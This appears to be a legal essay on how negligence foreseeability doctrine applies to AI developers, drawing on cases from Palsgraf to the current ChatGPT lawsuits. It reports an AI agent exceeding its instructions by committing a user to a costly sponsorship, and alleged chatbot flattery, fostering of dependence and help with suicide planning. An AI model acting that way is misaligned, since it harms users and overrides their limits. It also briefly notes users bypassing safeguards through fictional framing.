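Developers may know about a pattern of use and still not respond to it effectively. In 2026, OpenAI was still working on how to recognise dangers that become clear only over time, which it called a difficult, long-term challenge. That October, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that a safeguard meant for this kind of danger had not worked.

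Studying usage records can also be legally awkward for a company, which may later have to explain why it did so little about a pattern it found. If regulators and courts considered only what developers actually knew, they would reward those that never looked and could truthfully say they did not know. A fairer test is what a developer would have learned from a reasonable search of its records, and Clio suggests that such a search need not cost much.

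## How courts decide whether a harm was foreseeable

To win a negligence case in the United States, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach was both a factual and a proximate cause of that injury. A breach is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The proximate cause requirement means that defendants are not liable for consequences too remote from their carelessness.

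Courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause. A harm can be foreseeable enough for one of these issues and not for another, and who decides also depends on the issue. In 1850 the English judge Baron Pollock said that defendants should not be liable for consequences "which no reasonable man would expect to follow" (quoted in Owen, 2009).

| Element | What has to be foreseeable | Who usually decides |
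|---|---|---|
| Duty | Some danger to people in the plaintiff's position | Judge |
| Breach | A risk serious enough to justify a precaution | Jury |
| Proximate cause | The type of harm that happened | Jury |

If a judge finds that the defendant owed no duty of care, the case ends, sometimes before the plaintiff has seen any of the defendant's internal documents. In a case against an AI developer, those documents may contain the best evidence of what the company foresaw.

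### Palsgraf and the duty of care

The most famous American case on duty of care began at a Brooklyn railway station in 1924. A man carrying a small package ran for a departing train, and two guards helping him aboard knocked the package onto the rails. It contained fireworks, but nothing about its appearance suggested this. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked scales at the other end of the platform onto Helen Palsgraf. She sued the railway, and a jury awarded her $6,000.

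New York's highest court reversed the award in 1928 by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the package, but not towards Mrs Palsgraf, because nobody could have foreseen any danger to someone standing so far away. Kaye quotes his remark that negligence is "a term of relation". Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote, as a question of proximate cause.

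Hylton, in *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, reads Cardozo's opinion as an attempt to make such cases more predictable by having judges decide them instead of juries. Who decides matters for AI because the people a model harms are often strangers to its developer. Jane Doe, for example, is suing OpenAI over reports that another person made with ChatGPT. Choi points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that many AI services are free to the public and may injure distant people whom nobody could have identified at release. He expects some courts to find that developers owe such people no duty, and others to treat the question as one of proximate cause.

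### How states differ

The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi reviewed the law of duty in every American jurisdiction for a study published in 2011. Abungu reports that Cardi found courts almost everywhere used foreseeability to decide whether a duty existed, often as the most important factor, but with little agreement on what had to be foreseeable. In almost equal numbers, courts referred to the harm, to harm to the particular plaintiff, to the risk, or to foreseeability in general. Most looked closely at the plaintiff's own injury or risk, and only a handful consistently considered whether the defendant's conduct had created a general kind of risk. At least 36 jurisdictions also named public policy as a central factor, so a judge could accept that a harm was foreseeable and still find no duty.

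Courts in some states no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. Arizona and Wisconsin made this change before Cardi's study, and New Mexico and Kentucky have made it since. Their courts reasoned that juries should decide foreseeability because it depends on the facts, and that judges had often misused it. Abungu places the states on a rough scale. Oregon's courts effectively presume a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume one, but allow strong policy reasons to displace it. New York's judges examine the details of each case. A lawsuit over the same injury from the same model could therefore reach a jury in Oregon but be dismissed in New York.

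California matters most for AI because many of the lawsuits against developers are there. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a man died after his pickup left the motorway and hit a lorry whose driver had stopped beside the road for a snack. The state's supreme court took a broad approach, holding that judges should decide whether a duty of care exists by considering a general category of conduct, here stopping beside a motorway, and leave the details of the accident to the jury.

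Foreseeability alone does not create a duty of care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that negligence law imposes a duty of care for purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim, however predictable the fraud was. Negligence law therefore excludes some of the most common and foreseeable misuses of AI. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

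### The cost of a safeguard

Once there is a duty, the jury decides whether the defendant was careless. Foreseeability matters here because people need to take more care when harm is likelier or more serious. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour, while the man who should have been aboard had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand wrote that the owner should have taken a precaution if

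B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

Courts apply the formula to a particular precaution. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's summary of his own research, explains that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable step the company could have taken that would have prevented the injury. Courts do not count the option of never building the system as such a step.

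Suppose a developer is considering a filter that would stop its chatbot from writing fake psychological reports about real people, the safeguard Doe wants from OpenAI. In this invented example, the filter costs $2 million a year, including the nuisance to psychologists with legitimate requests. The chatbot has 800 million users, and each year one in 10 million uses it to harm somebody in this way, which makes 80 victims. If each suffers a $100,000 loss, the total is $8 million. The filter would stop half of these cases, preventing $4 million of harm. Because that exceeds the filter's cost, the developer would be careless not to install it. If only one user in 20 million misused the chatbot this way, the harm prevented would equal the cost.

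A jury should judge carelessness by the risk beforehand, not by the injury that followed. Cardi gives the example of two people who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, though they will owe very different amounts in damages.

### When nobody knows the probability

Developers seldom know P for a new misuse. Suppose the developer in the example knows only that the rate is between one user in a million and one in 100 million.

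| Rate of misuse | Victims a year | Harm the filter prevents | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 800 | $40 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10 million | 80 | $4 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100 million | 8 | $0.4 million | No |

If the developer considers the three rates equally likely, the filter prevents an average of $14.8 million of harm, so the developer should install it. Not knowing P is therefore no reason to treat it as zero. But without the highest rate, the average falls to $2.2 million, barely more than the filter's cost, and the developer may have no good evidence for including or excluding that rate. Jurors also have to choose a figure, and they do so after the harm has happened, when hindsight bias may make it seem more likely than it was.

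The developer could also study which rate is correct before installing the filter. There is a one-in-three chance that the lowest rate is correct, in which case installing the filter would waste $1.6 million, so a study that settled the question would be worth up to about $530,000. Once a model is in use, searching its records with a tool like Clio may cost far less than that.

Ramakrishnan warns, however, that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Rane similarly argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that what anyone can foresee about an AI system depends largely on how diligently its developers study it, and that they currently have little incentive to do so.

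In principle, courts ask what a reasonable developer would have known. Choi takes this to include techniques in common use, but not the latest research. On that view, a court could expect a company to hire people to attack its model before release, but probably not to use Jones and colleagues' method of forecasting rare failures. The whole industry can also fall below the standard, so copying competitors is not a complete defence. If nobody ran a test, the plaintiff has to show what it would have found, which is difficult in practice.

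### The type of harm and the way it happens

To decide proximate cause, American courts commonly ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Two appeals decided in London in the 1960s, one from Australia and one from Scotland, remain the standard illustrations of this kind of rule.

In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding, caught fire a couple of days later and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could foresee that the oil would foul the wharf, but could not reasonably have known that it would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the operators were not liable for the fire because it was a different type of damage from fouling. It no longer mattered that the spill had caused the fire directly.

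*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) arose from an accident in Edinburgh. Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, badly burning one of the boys, who was eight. The House of Lords held that the harm was foreseeable because a child could be expected to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. The type of harm had to be foreseeable, but not the way it came about.

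Choi applies the same rule to AI developers. Even if a model's behaviour is too unpredictable for anyone to foresee a specific harm, he thinks the developer is probably still responsible as long as it should have foreseen the general nature of the harm. He is much less persuaded by the argument that the model was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation.

The *Wagon Mound* fire also shows how much a finding of foreseeability depends on the evidence in each case. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately and won in 1966. This time the judge found that a competent engineer would have recognised a slight risk of fire. The operators had no good reason to let the oil escape and could have stopped it at no cost, so even a slight risk was too much (in Hand's terms, P was tiny but B was zero). The wharf's owners could not easily argue this in the earlier case,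 because if the fire was foreseeable, their own welders had been careless too.

### Risks that make conduct careless

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability" and limits defendants' liability to harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless.

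In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Keeping the gun would have prevented the injury, but a defendant is liable only if the harm was one of the reasons to take the precaution.

Suppose a developer carelessly leaves out an age check meant to keep children away from sexual content. An adult fraudster whom the check would have deterred uses the model to defraud a pensioner. The missing check would not make the developer liable for the fraud, because preventing fraud was not the check's purpose. The pensioner would have to identify another precaution that the developer should have taken against fraud.

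The Restatement applies the same limit when another person's act comes between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. If the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked such an act, the act does not free the defendant from liability, even if it was a crime. A developer that should have installed a safeguard against stalkers cannot escape liability merely because a stalker caused the harm. Courts have not always followed this reasoning, particularly when the criminal used a lawful product.

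In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) say the modern trend is that a third party's misuse cuts off liability only if it was unforeseeable. They add that developers' own public warnings about misuse will help plaintiffs show that the developers foresaw it. This is another reason to worry that developers have an incentive to stay silent about dangers.

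Developers have a better argument when somebody else has changed the model. Choi thinks a harm is harder to foresee if a third party's retraining has made the model behave very differently from the original. But developers that publish weights know that people will retrain them and that removing the safeguards is cheap. They could reasonably claim not to have foreseen a new ability that the retraining added, but hardly the loss of the safeguards.

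### How broadly to describe the harm

To apply the rule in *Hughes*, a court must decide what counts as a type of harm. The House of Lords could have described the boy's injury as burns from an explosion, in which case he would have lost. The Privy Council could have described the fire as damage to a wharf from spilled oil, and the wharf's owners would have had a much better case.

Later English cases did not settle how broadly to describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The liquid did not splash anyone, but a minute or two later an unexpected chemical reaction made it erupt and burn a man standing nearby. He lost because the Court of Appeal held that splashing was foreseeable but an eruption was not. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotting boat near some flats, and two teenagers jacked it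 up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children would climb on the boat and fall through it. The House of Lords disagreed and found for the boy, because children meddle with abandoned things in all sorts of ways.

| Case | Broad description | Narrow description | Court's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wagon Mound* (1961) | Damage from spilled oil | Damage from burning oil | Narrow, not liable |
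| *Hughes* (1963) | Burns from a lamp | Burns from an explosion | Broad, liable |
| *Doughty* (1964) | Burns from hot liquid | Burns from a chemical eruption | Narrow, not liable |
| *Jolley* (2000) | Injury from meddling with a boat | Injury from a jacked-up boat falling on someone | Broad, liable |

In each case, the defendant could foresee the harm if it was described broadly but not if it was described narrowly, so the choice of description decided the case. It is hard to find a principle that explains why a paraffin explosion was only an unusual way to be burned, while an eruption of hot liquid was a different type of accident.

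American courts have the same freedom. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that this was foreseeable. The Restatement's commentary accepts that a harm may have several plausible descriptions that lead to different results, and leaves such cases to the jury's common sense. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" in practice, and say that courts sometimes declare a harm unforeseeable because they think making the defendant pay would be unfair or undesirable.

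The Restatement's rule narrows the choice a little by tying the description of the harm to the defendant's alleged carelessness. If Doe argues that OpenAI released GPT-4o with poor safeguards against harassment, the court must ask whether fake psychological reports are the kind of harassment those safeguards should have prevented. If she argues that the company should not have restored a dangerous man's account, the relevant risk is that he would hurt somebody, and the form of the reports hardly matters. Plaintiffs can therefore influence how broadly the harm is described by choosing which missing precaution to allege. But they still have to prove that the precaution was reasonable, which is harder for a vague one such as "more testing".

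### The argument for broad categories

Abungu wants courts deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care to always treat personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous AI agent (misalignment means the agent pursues something people did not intend). He would leave the rules on breach and proximate cause unchanged, so a developer could still argue that it took reasonable care or that the particular injury was too freakish for it to be liable.

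Abungu gives the example of a hospital AI agent that schedules operations and wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. In a state where judges examine the details, the family might have to show that this error was predictable. The developer would reply that the error arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under his rule, the judge would need to know only that a malfunctioning agent had injured somebody, and the case would continue.

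Abungu's justification is that developers create the unpredictability themselves, through what he calls abstraction choices. Engineers simplify a problem by deciding what to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, takes the supply of water and beans as given. He argues that AI developers similarly leave out whether anyone can understand the system. They give a model a goal, let training find a way to reach it, and accept that they won't be able to predict how it will behave in every situation.

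Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs when a defendant's conduct made the facts hard to prove. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them and would have seen what happened. California's supreme court therefore required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

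Abungu's argument is weaker for general-purpose models than for simpler systems. He suggests that developers could use more transparent designs, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. But a decision tree can't hold a conversation or write a program. For most of what general-purpose models do, the only realistic alternative was to leave them unbuilt, and Weil points out that courts do not treat that as a reasonable precaution. Abungu's argument is stronger when applied to developers' smaller choices that affect how predictable an agent is, such as which tools it can use and how long it can work before a person has to approve its actions.

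His category is also so broad that almost any claim of personal injury by an agent would fit it. In practice, this would come close to removing foreseeability from the duty decision, as Arizona has done. Abungu accepts a low threshold because he trusts juries to reject weak claims later, but he bases that trust on the rules juries are supposed to apply, not on a study of their verdicts. The proposal also wouldn't help people who have lost only money, as most fraud victims have.

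### Foreseeable categories under breach and proximate cause

Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), though he writes mainly about whether deployers have been careless. He argues that negligence requires only a foreseeable category of harm, so the unpredictability of AI matters less than many scholars think. Part of his reason is that current systems do specific tasks, which makes their failures easy to name, such as a wrong analysis from a diagnostic tool or a self-driving car crash.

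That reason does not apply to a general-purpose model, which has no specific task. Herbosch accepts that more general systems might one day make even the category of harm unpredictable. But so far, the main categories of misuse, including fraud, hacking and sexual deepfakes, have mostly been public knowledge for years. A developer would find it hard to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen them. That argument would be more plausible for a new category, as it might have been for emotional dependence on the first chatbots before Weizenbaum warned about it.

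In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that courts should take a broad view of foreseeability when they consider proximate cause. A developer would be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. Abungu thinks the rules on proximate cause already give plaintiffs a fair chance. The two proposals could work together, since a plaintiff whose case reaches the jury because the judge accepted a broad description of the harm may still lose if the jury adopts a narrow one.

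### Dividing the fault

*Acting with AI* objects that a broad category of foreseeable harm does not help a court divide fault among several parties. In one of its examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. It is easy to foresee that an agent will sometimes exceed its instructions, but a court must still decide how much of the loss belongs to the user who gave a loose instruction, the company that sold the agent, or the developer of the underlying model.

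The paper proposes that courts use the log of the user's requests and the agent's actions to find where the agent departed from its task. If the agent changed its goals without checking with the user, the company behind it would bear more of the responsibility. If the user controlled every step, the agent would count as a tool, and ordinary rules on defective products would apply. The paper also says developers should build agents that check important limits with the user and keep records good enough for a court to use.

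Log evidence is most useful when an agent has gone beyond its instructions. It is less useful for misuse, where the log may show that the model did exactly what a stalker or fraudster asked. Whether the developer should have prevented the misuse depends on what it knew and what safeguards it could have installed, and the log of one conversation will not show either. If the stalker ran a published model on his own computer, there may be no log at all.

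The objection is correct, but it does not defeat Abungu's proposal, because courts already treat duty and the division of fault as separate questions. In the case of the lorry parked beside the motorway, California's supreme court used a very broad category to find a duty. That was compatible with the jury's earlier decision to assign 90 per cent of the fault to the dead man and 10 per cent to the lorry driver. Juries set such percentages by judging how careless each person was and how much each contributed to the harm. They could do the same for a user, a deployer and a developer, although they would have less experience to guide them.

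A developer may have to pay more than its share of the fault. Suppose a jury awards a victim $1 million and finds a stalker 80 per cent at fault and a developer 20 per cent, but the stalker has no money. In some states each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim would receive $200,000. In others she could collect the full $1 million from the developer.

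## Court cases about harmful uses of lawful products, from fertiliser to chatbots

Crime victims have often sued the companies whose lawful products the criminals used, and they have usually lost. Both sides in the new chatbot lawsuits can draw on these older cases, which concern products such as fertiliser, airliners and guns. None of the suits against AI developers discussed here had reached a verdict by early December 2026.

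### Fertiliser bombs

In February 1993 terrorists set off a bomb made mainly from fertiliser in the car park under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued several fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they should have used additives to make their products harder to turn into explosives. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

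The judges thought the manufacturers could have foreseen such an attack only as a remote possibility. The Port Authority could point to an accidental explosion about fifty years earlier, one bombing in the United States in 1970, and scattered attacks abroad. The fertiliser was also safe when it left the factory, and the bombers made it dangerous by combining it with other chemicals. The judges held that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent this misuse, and that the terrorists' crime broke the chain of causation anyway.

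In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made from ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Victims sued the manufacturer ICI, alleging that it had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as ordinary fertiliser. They lost in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998). Under Oklahoma law, a manufacturer is normally not responsible for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime unless it had reason to expect the crime. The judges reasoned that making such a bomb took scarce ingredients and considerable skill, so very few people could do it.

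That argument is weaker than it looks, because a jury weighing a precaution would have to consider how many people one bomber could kill as well as how few bombers there were. It may also be less useful to AI developers, whose products can make difficult crimes easier. A developer whose tests show that novices gain little from its model, as novices did in Active Site's laboratory trial, can still argue that few people could commit the crime. It would struggle to argue this if its tests showed that the model gave novices the skill they lacked.

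### Hijacked aircraft

The families of people killed on 11 September 2001 did better, at least at first. They sued the airlines and security companies for letting the hijackers board, and some sued Boeing for building cockpit doors that were too easy to break through. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss these claims.

The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people on the ground. Hellerstein disagreed, because the airlines controlled who boarded and everyone knows that a hijacked plane may crash into something. Boeing argued that nobody could have foreseen the attacks and that the hijackers' crimes broke the chain of causation. Hellerstein accepted that no earlier attack had combined a hijacking with a suicide bombing, but noted that terrorists had often done each separately. He said he could not conclude before hearing evidence that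 a manufacturer had no reason to foresee a crash after intruders took over the cockpit.

Boeing relied on the fertiliser cases, but a cockpit door is partly there to keep people out, whereas fertiliser is not meant to prevent bombings. The families could also point to stronger doors as a practical precaution. After the attacks, American regulators gave airlines until April 2003 to fit them, which suggests that manufacturers could have done so earlier.

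Hellerstein assumed the families' allegations were true, as judges must at that stage. The families' remaining suits were later settled, so no jury tested those allegations. His ruling still matters to AI developers because he let a case continue in which the kind of harm and the steps leading to it were familiar but the combination was new, as is true of many misuses of AI.

### Guns

Gun manufacturers can hardly deny that shootings are foreseeable, so the cases against them show what happens when nobody disputes that point. In *Hamilton v. Beretta*, relatives of people killed with handguns accused manufacturers of carelessly distributing guns through dealers who supplied the illegal market. After a four-week trial, a jury found 15 of 25 manufacturers negligent, but it awarded damages only to one survivor of a shooting and his mother, about $4 million in all. Nobody had found the gun, so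 the court divided liability by market share, and the three manufacturers held liable owed about $522,000 between them.

New York's highest court rejected this result in 2001. It held that foreseeability alone does not create a duty of care, and that gun manufacturers had too little control over criminals whose guns had passed through distributors, dealers and often several later owners. The judges also feared unlimited liability, because anyone in the country might be shot. However, they left open the possibility of a duty if a manufacturer knew, or had reason to know, that a particular distributor was regularly supplying traffickers.

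In 2005 Congress protected gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes other people commit with their products. One exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns and thereby cause the harm. Mexico tried to use this exception, alleging that American manufacturers had helped rogue dealers supply drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding a crime means taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers helped with, and knowing that some dealers break the law is not enough.

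AI developers have no such legal protection. *Hamilton* is therefore the more useful gun case for them, because the New York court decided it under ordinary negligence law.

### Video recorders and internet connections

Copyright law has its own rule for products with both lawful and unlawful uses. Film studios sued Sony because people were recording television programmes with its Betamax machines. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that selling a copying device does not make the seller liable if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was one such use. Sony also had no ongoing contact with buyers that would have let it stop the copying.

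The court later made an exception for companies that encourage infringement, in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026), it considered a company that did have continuing contact with its customers. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion because Cox kept serving many of these people. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026, holding that a provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. It is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, as shown by encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it.

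There is little reason to expect courts to apply this rule to injuries, though developers would benefit if they did, because general-purpose models have so many lawful uses. *Cox* and *Smith & Wesson* are about helping someone else break the law, for which courts require knowledge or intent. Negligence requires neither, so the two rulings help a developer accused of aiding a crime much more than one accused of carelessness. Several of the suits against OpenAI make both accusations.

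### What influenced the judges

The table compares the five cases about injuries.

| Case | Earlier misuse | Control after sale | Precaution proposed | Wrongdoers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arcadian* (1999) | Rare | None | Additives | Terrorists | Dismissed |
| *Gaines-Tabb* (1998) | Rare | None | Safer formula and sales | Terrorists | Dismissed |
| *September 11* (2003) | Many hijackings | Airlines chose who boarded | Screening, stronger doors | Terrorists | Continued, then settled |
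| *Hamilton* (2001) | Constant | Little | Stricter control of dealers | Many unknown criminals | No duty |
| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | Constant | Little | Stricter control of dealers | Dealers and cartels | Dismissed under the gun statute |

The wrongdoer committed a deliberate crime in every case, so a crime does not automatically protect the manufacturer. A long history of misuse does not guarantee that the victims will succeed either, since the gun suits would then have been the easiest to win. Whether the manufacturer had control over the product and whether it could have taken a specific, practical precaution seem to explain the results better. However, five cases cannot prove this, and Boeing had no more control over its aircraft after selling them than the fertiliser companies had over their fertiliser.

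A developer that runs a model on its own servers has far more control than any of these manufacturers, because it can step in while someone is still planning a crime. A developer that publishes the weights is more like a fertiliser company, except that it knows people can cheaply strip out the safeguards. *Hamilton* also suggests that a developer is more likely to owe a duty once it knows a particular customer is misusing its model, because the New York judges would have considered a duty if a manufacturer had known which distributors were supplying traffickers.

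The burden of precautions varies more for AI than for doors or fertiliser. Closing an account that staff have already judged dangerous costs almost nothing, while having people review every conversation about violence would be ruinously expensive and would intrude on novelists, historians and worried parents.

Fertiliser, unlike a chatbot, cannot answer questions about how to use it. According to Claims Journal (2026), Jay Edelson, a lawyer for victims of a school shooting in Canada, drew a similar contrast with search engines, saying his case was not about someone typing "Where can I buy a gun?" into Google. The contrast has more force when a chatbot encourages a person or adapts its advice to a plan than when it repeats facts from a public manual.

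### Garcia and the duty of a chatbot company

In *Garcia*, the person harmed was the user. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character Technologies' app, which lets people talk to AI characters, and had exchanged messages with a character from *Game of Thrones* moments before his death.

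In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in May 2025 that most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's death could continue. Judge Anne Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so she did not find that the company's chatbot app had caused the death.

The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law normally requires people to prevent a suicide only if they have taken custody or control of the person, as a hospital does. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control of an app in the same way. But under another Florida rule, anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", and who can control that risk, has a duty to reduce it. Conway held that releasing the app had created such a risk.

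Garcia's evidence of foreseeability was general. She alleged that Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, and that Google had refused to release an earlier model, built by the same founders, for safety reasons. The duty did not depend on anyone predicting that a boy would fall in love with a fictional queen. Abungu recommends this broad approach to duty, though Conway took it from a 1992 Florida case about an electricity company.

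For the strict liability claims, Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and judges have rejected claims that violent video games were defective because of their content. Conway allowed claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not claims about the ideas the characters expressed. Design and ideas will be difficult to separate in a chatbot, since training shapes both its manner and what it writes.

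The defendants also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech, but she did not rule that it isn't, leaving the question to later courts.

The claims against Google are the most instructive for developers of general-purpose models, because Google did not run the app. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying model and the specialised computing services the app needed. Conway held that Google could therefore be liable as a component manufacturer if the component was defective or if Google had substantially helped to build it into a defective product. Merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim required actual knowledge, and she thought Google's internal research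 on the dangers could plausibly show it.

No higher court reviewed this reasoning. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, but the case settled before that could be tested.

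### Raine and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the family's complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context.

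In its answer, OpenAI also blamed Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It pointed to its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbade users to seek help in harming themselves or to bypass the safeguards.

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product defect claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms therefore weaken this defence somewhat, because companies seldom forbid uses they have not foreseen. The 100 referrals to help are good evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but they weaken the defence in the same way, since OpenAI took those precautions because it expected suicidal people to use ChatGPT.

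The defence is more persuasive on narrower points. Users sometimes disguise a request as fiction to get an answer, and a jury could decide that this contributed to the harm and reduce the damages. OpenAI could also argue that it did not foresee how its safeguards would perform over months of conversation. It published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning six months after Raine died, so his parents need other evidence of what the company knew while he was alive.

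### Twelve cases in one proceeding

The Raine case is now one of 12 that Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court has grouped together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He ordered the coordination on 3 February 2026 so that a single judge could manage the documents, witnesses and legal questions the cases share. OpenAI supported coordination. Raine's father and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. Murphy paused most work on the cases until a trial judge took over. He made no finding about whether ChatGPT is defective or harmed anyone.

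The lawyers who asked for coordination attribute the harm to ChatGPT's design. They say its memory for intimate details, human mannerisms, flattery and constant availability foster dependence. This lets them argue that many different injuries came from the same few design choices. Their argument also fits the history of OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o. But each family must still prove that the design caused its own loss, and many of the people involved had other troubles.

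First County Bank's case is closer to the older precedents because the victim was the user's mother, not the user. He had allegedly become deluded with ChatGPT's encouragement before he killed her and himself. His estate has also sued, in federal court. Kang (2026), in *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*, reports that OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that suit, arguing that it largely repeated the mother's. The two suits are an unusual test of whether courts will treat a user as a victim of the product, a wrongdoer who misused it, or both.

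### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and seriously wounded five others at Florida State University. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of those killed, alleges that the accused gunman, a student, had discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months. She says ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs and explained how to operate them, and that he was still consulting it on campus shortly before he opened fire.

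OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It may well be true that no employee knew his plan, but Joshi claims that OpenAI should have known. She argues that "any thinking human" who read the conversations together would have realised he was about to hurt people, and that OpenAI should have built a system to detect this and pass such cases to a person for review.

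OpenAI's reply is about the single event, but Joshi's proposed safeguard addresses the pathway to such events and would not require a prediction about any particular student. To win, she will probably have to show that the safeguard could have distinguished this student from the many people who ask about guns for sport, fiction or self-defence, which looks easier in hindsight than it was at the time.

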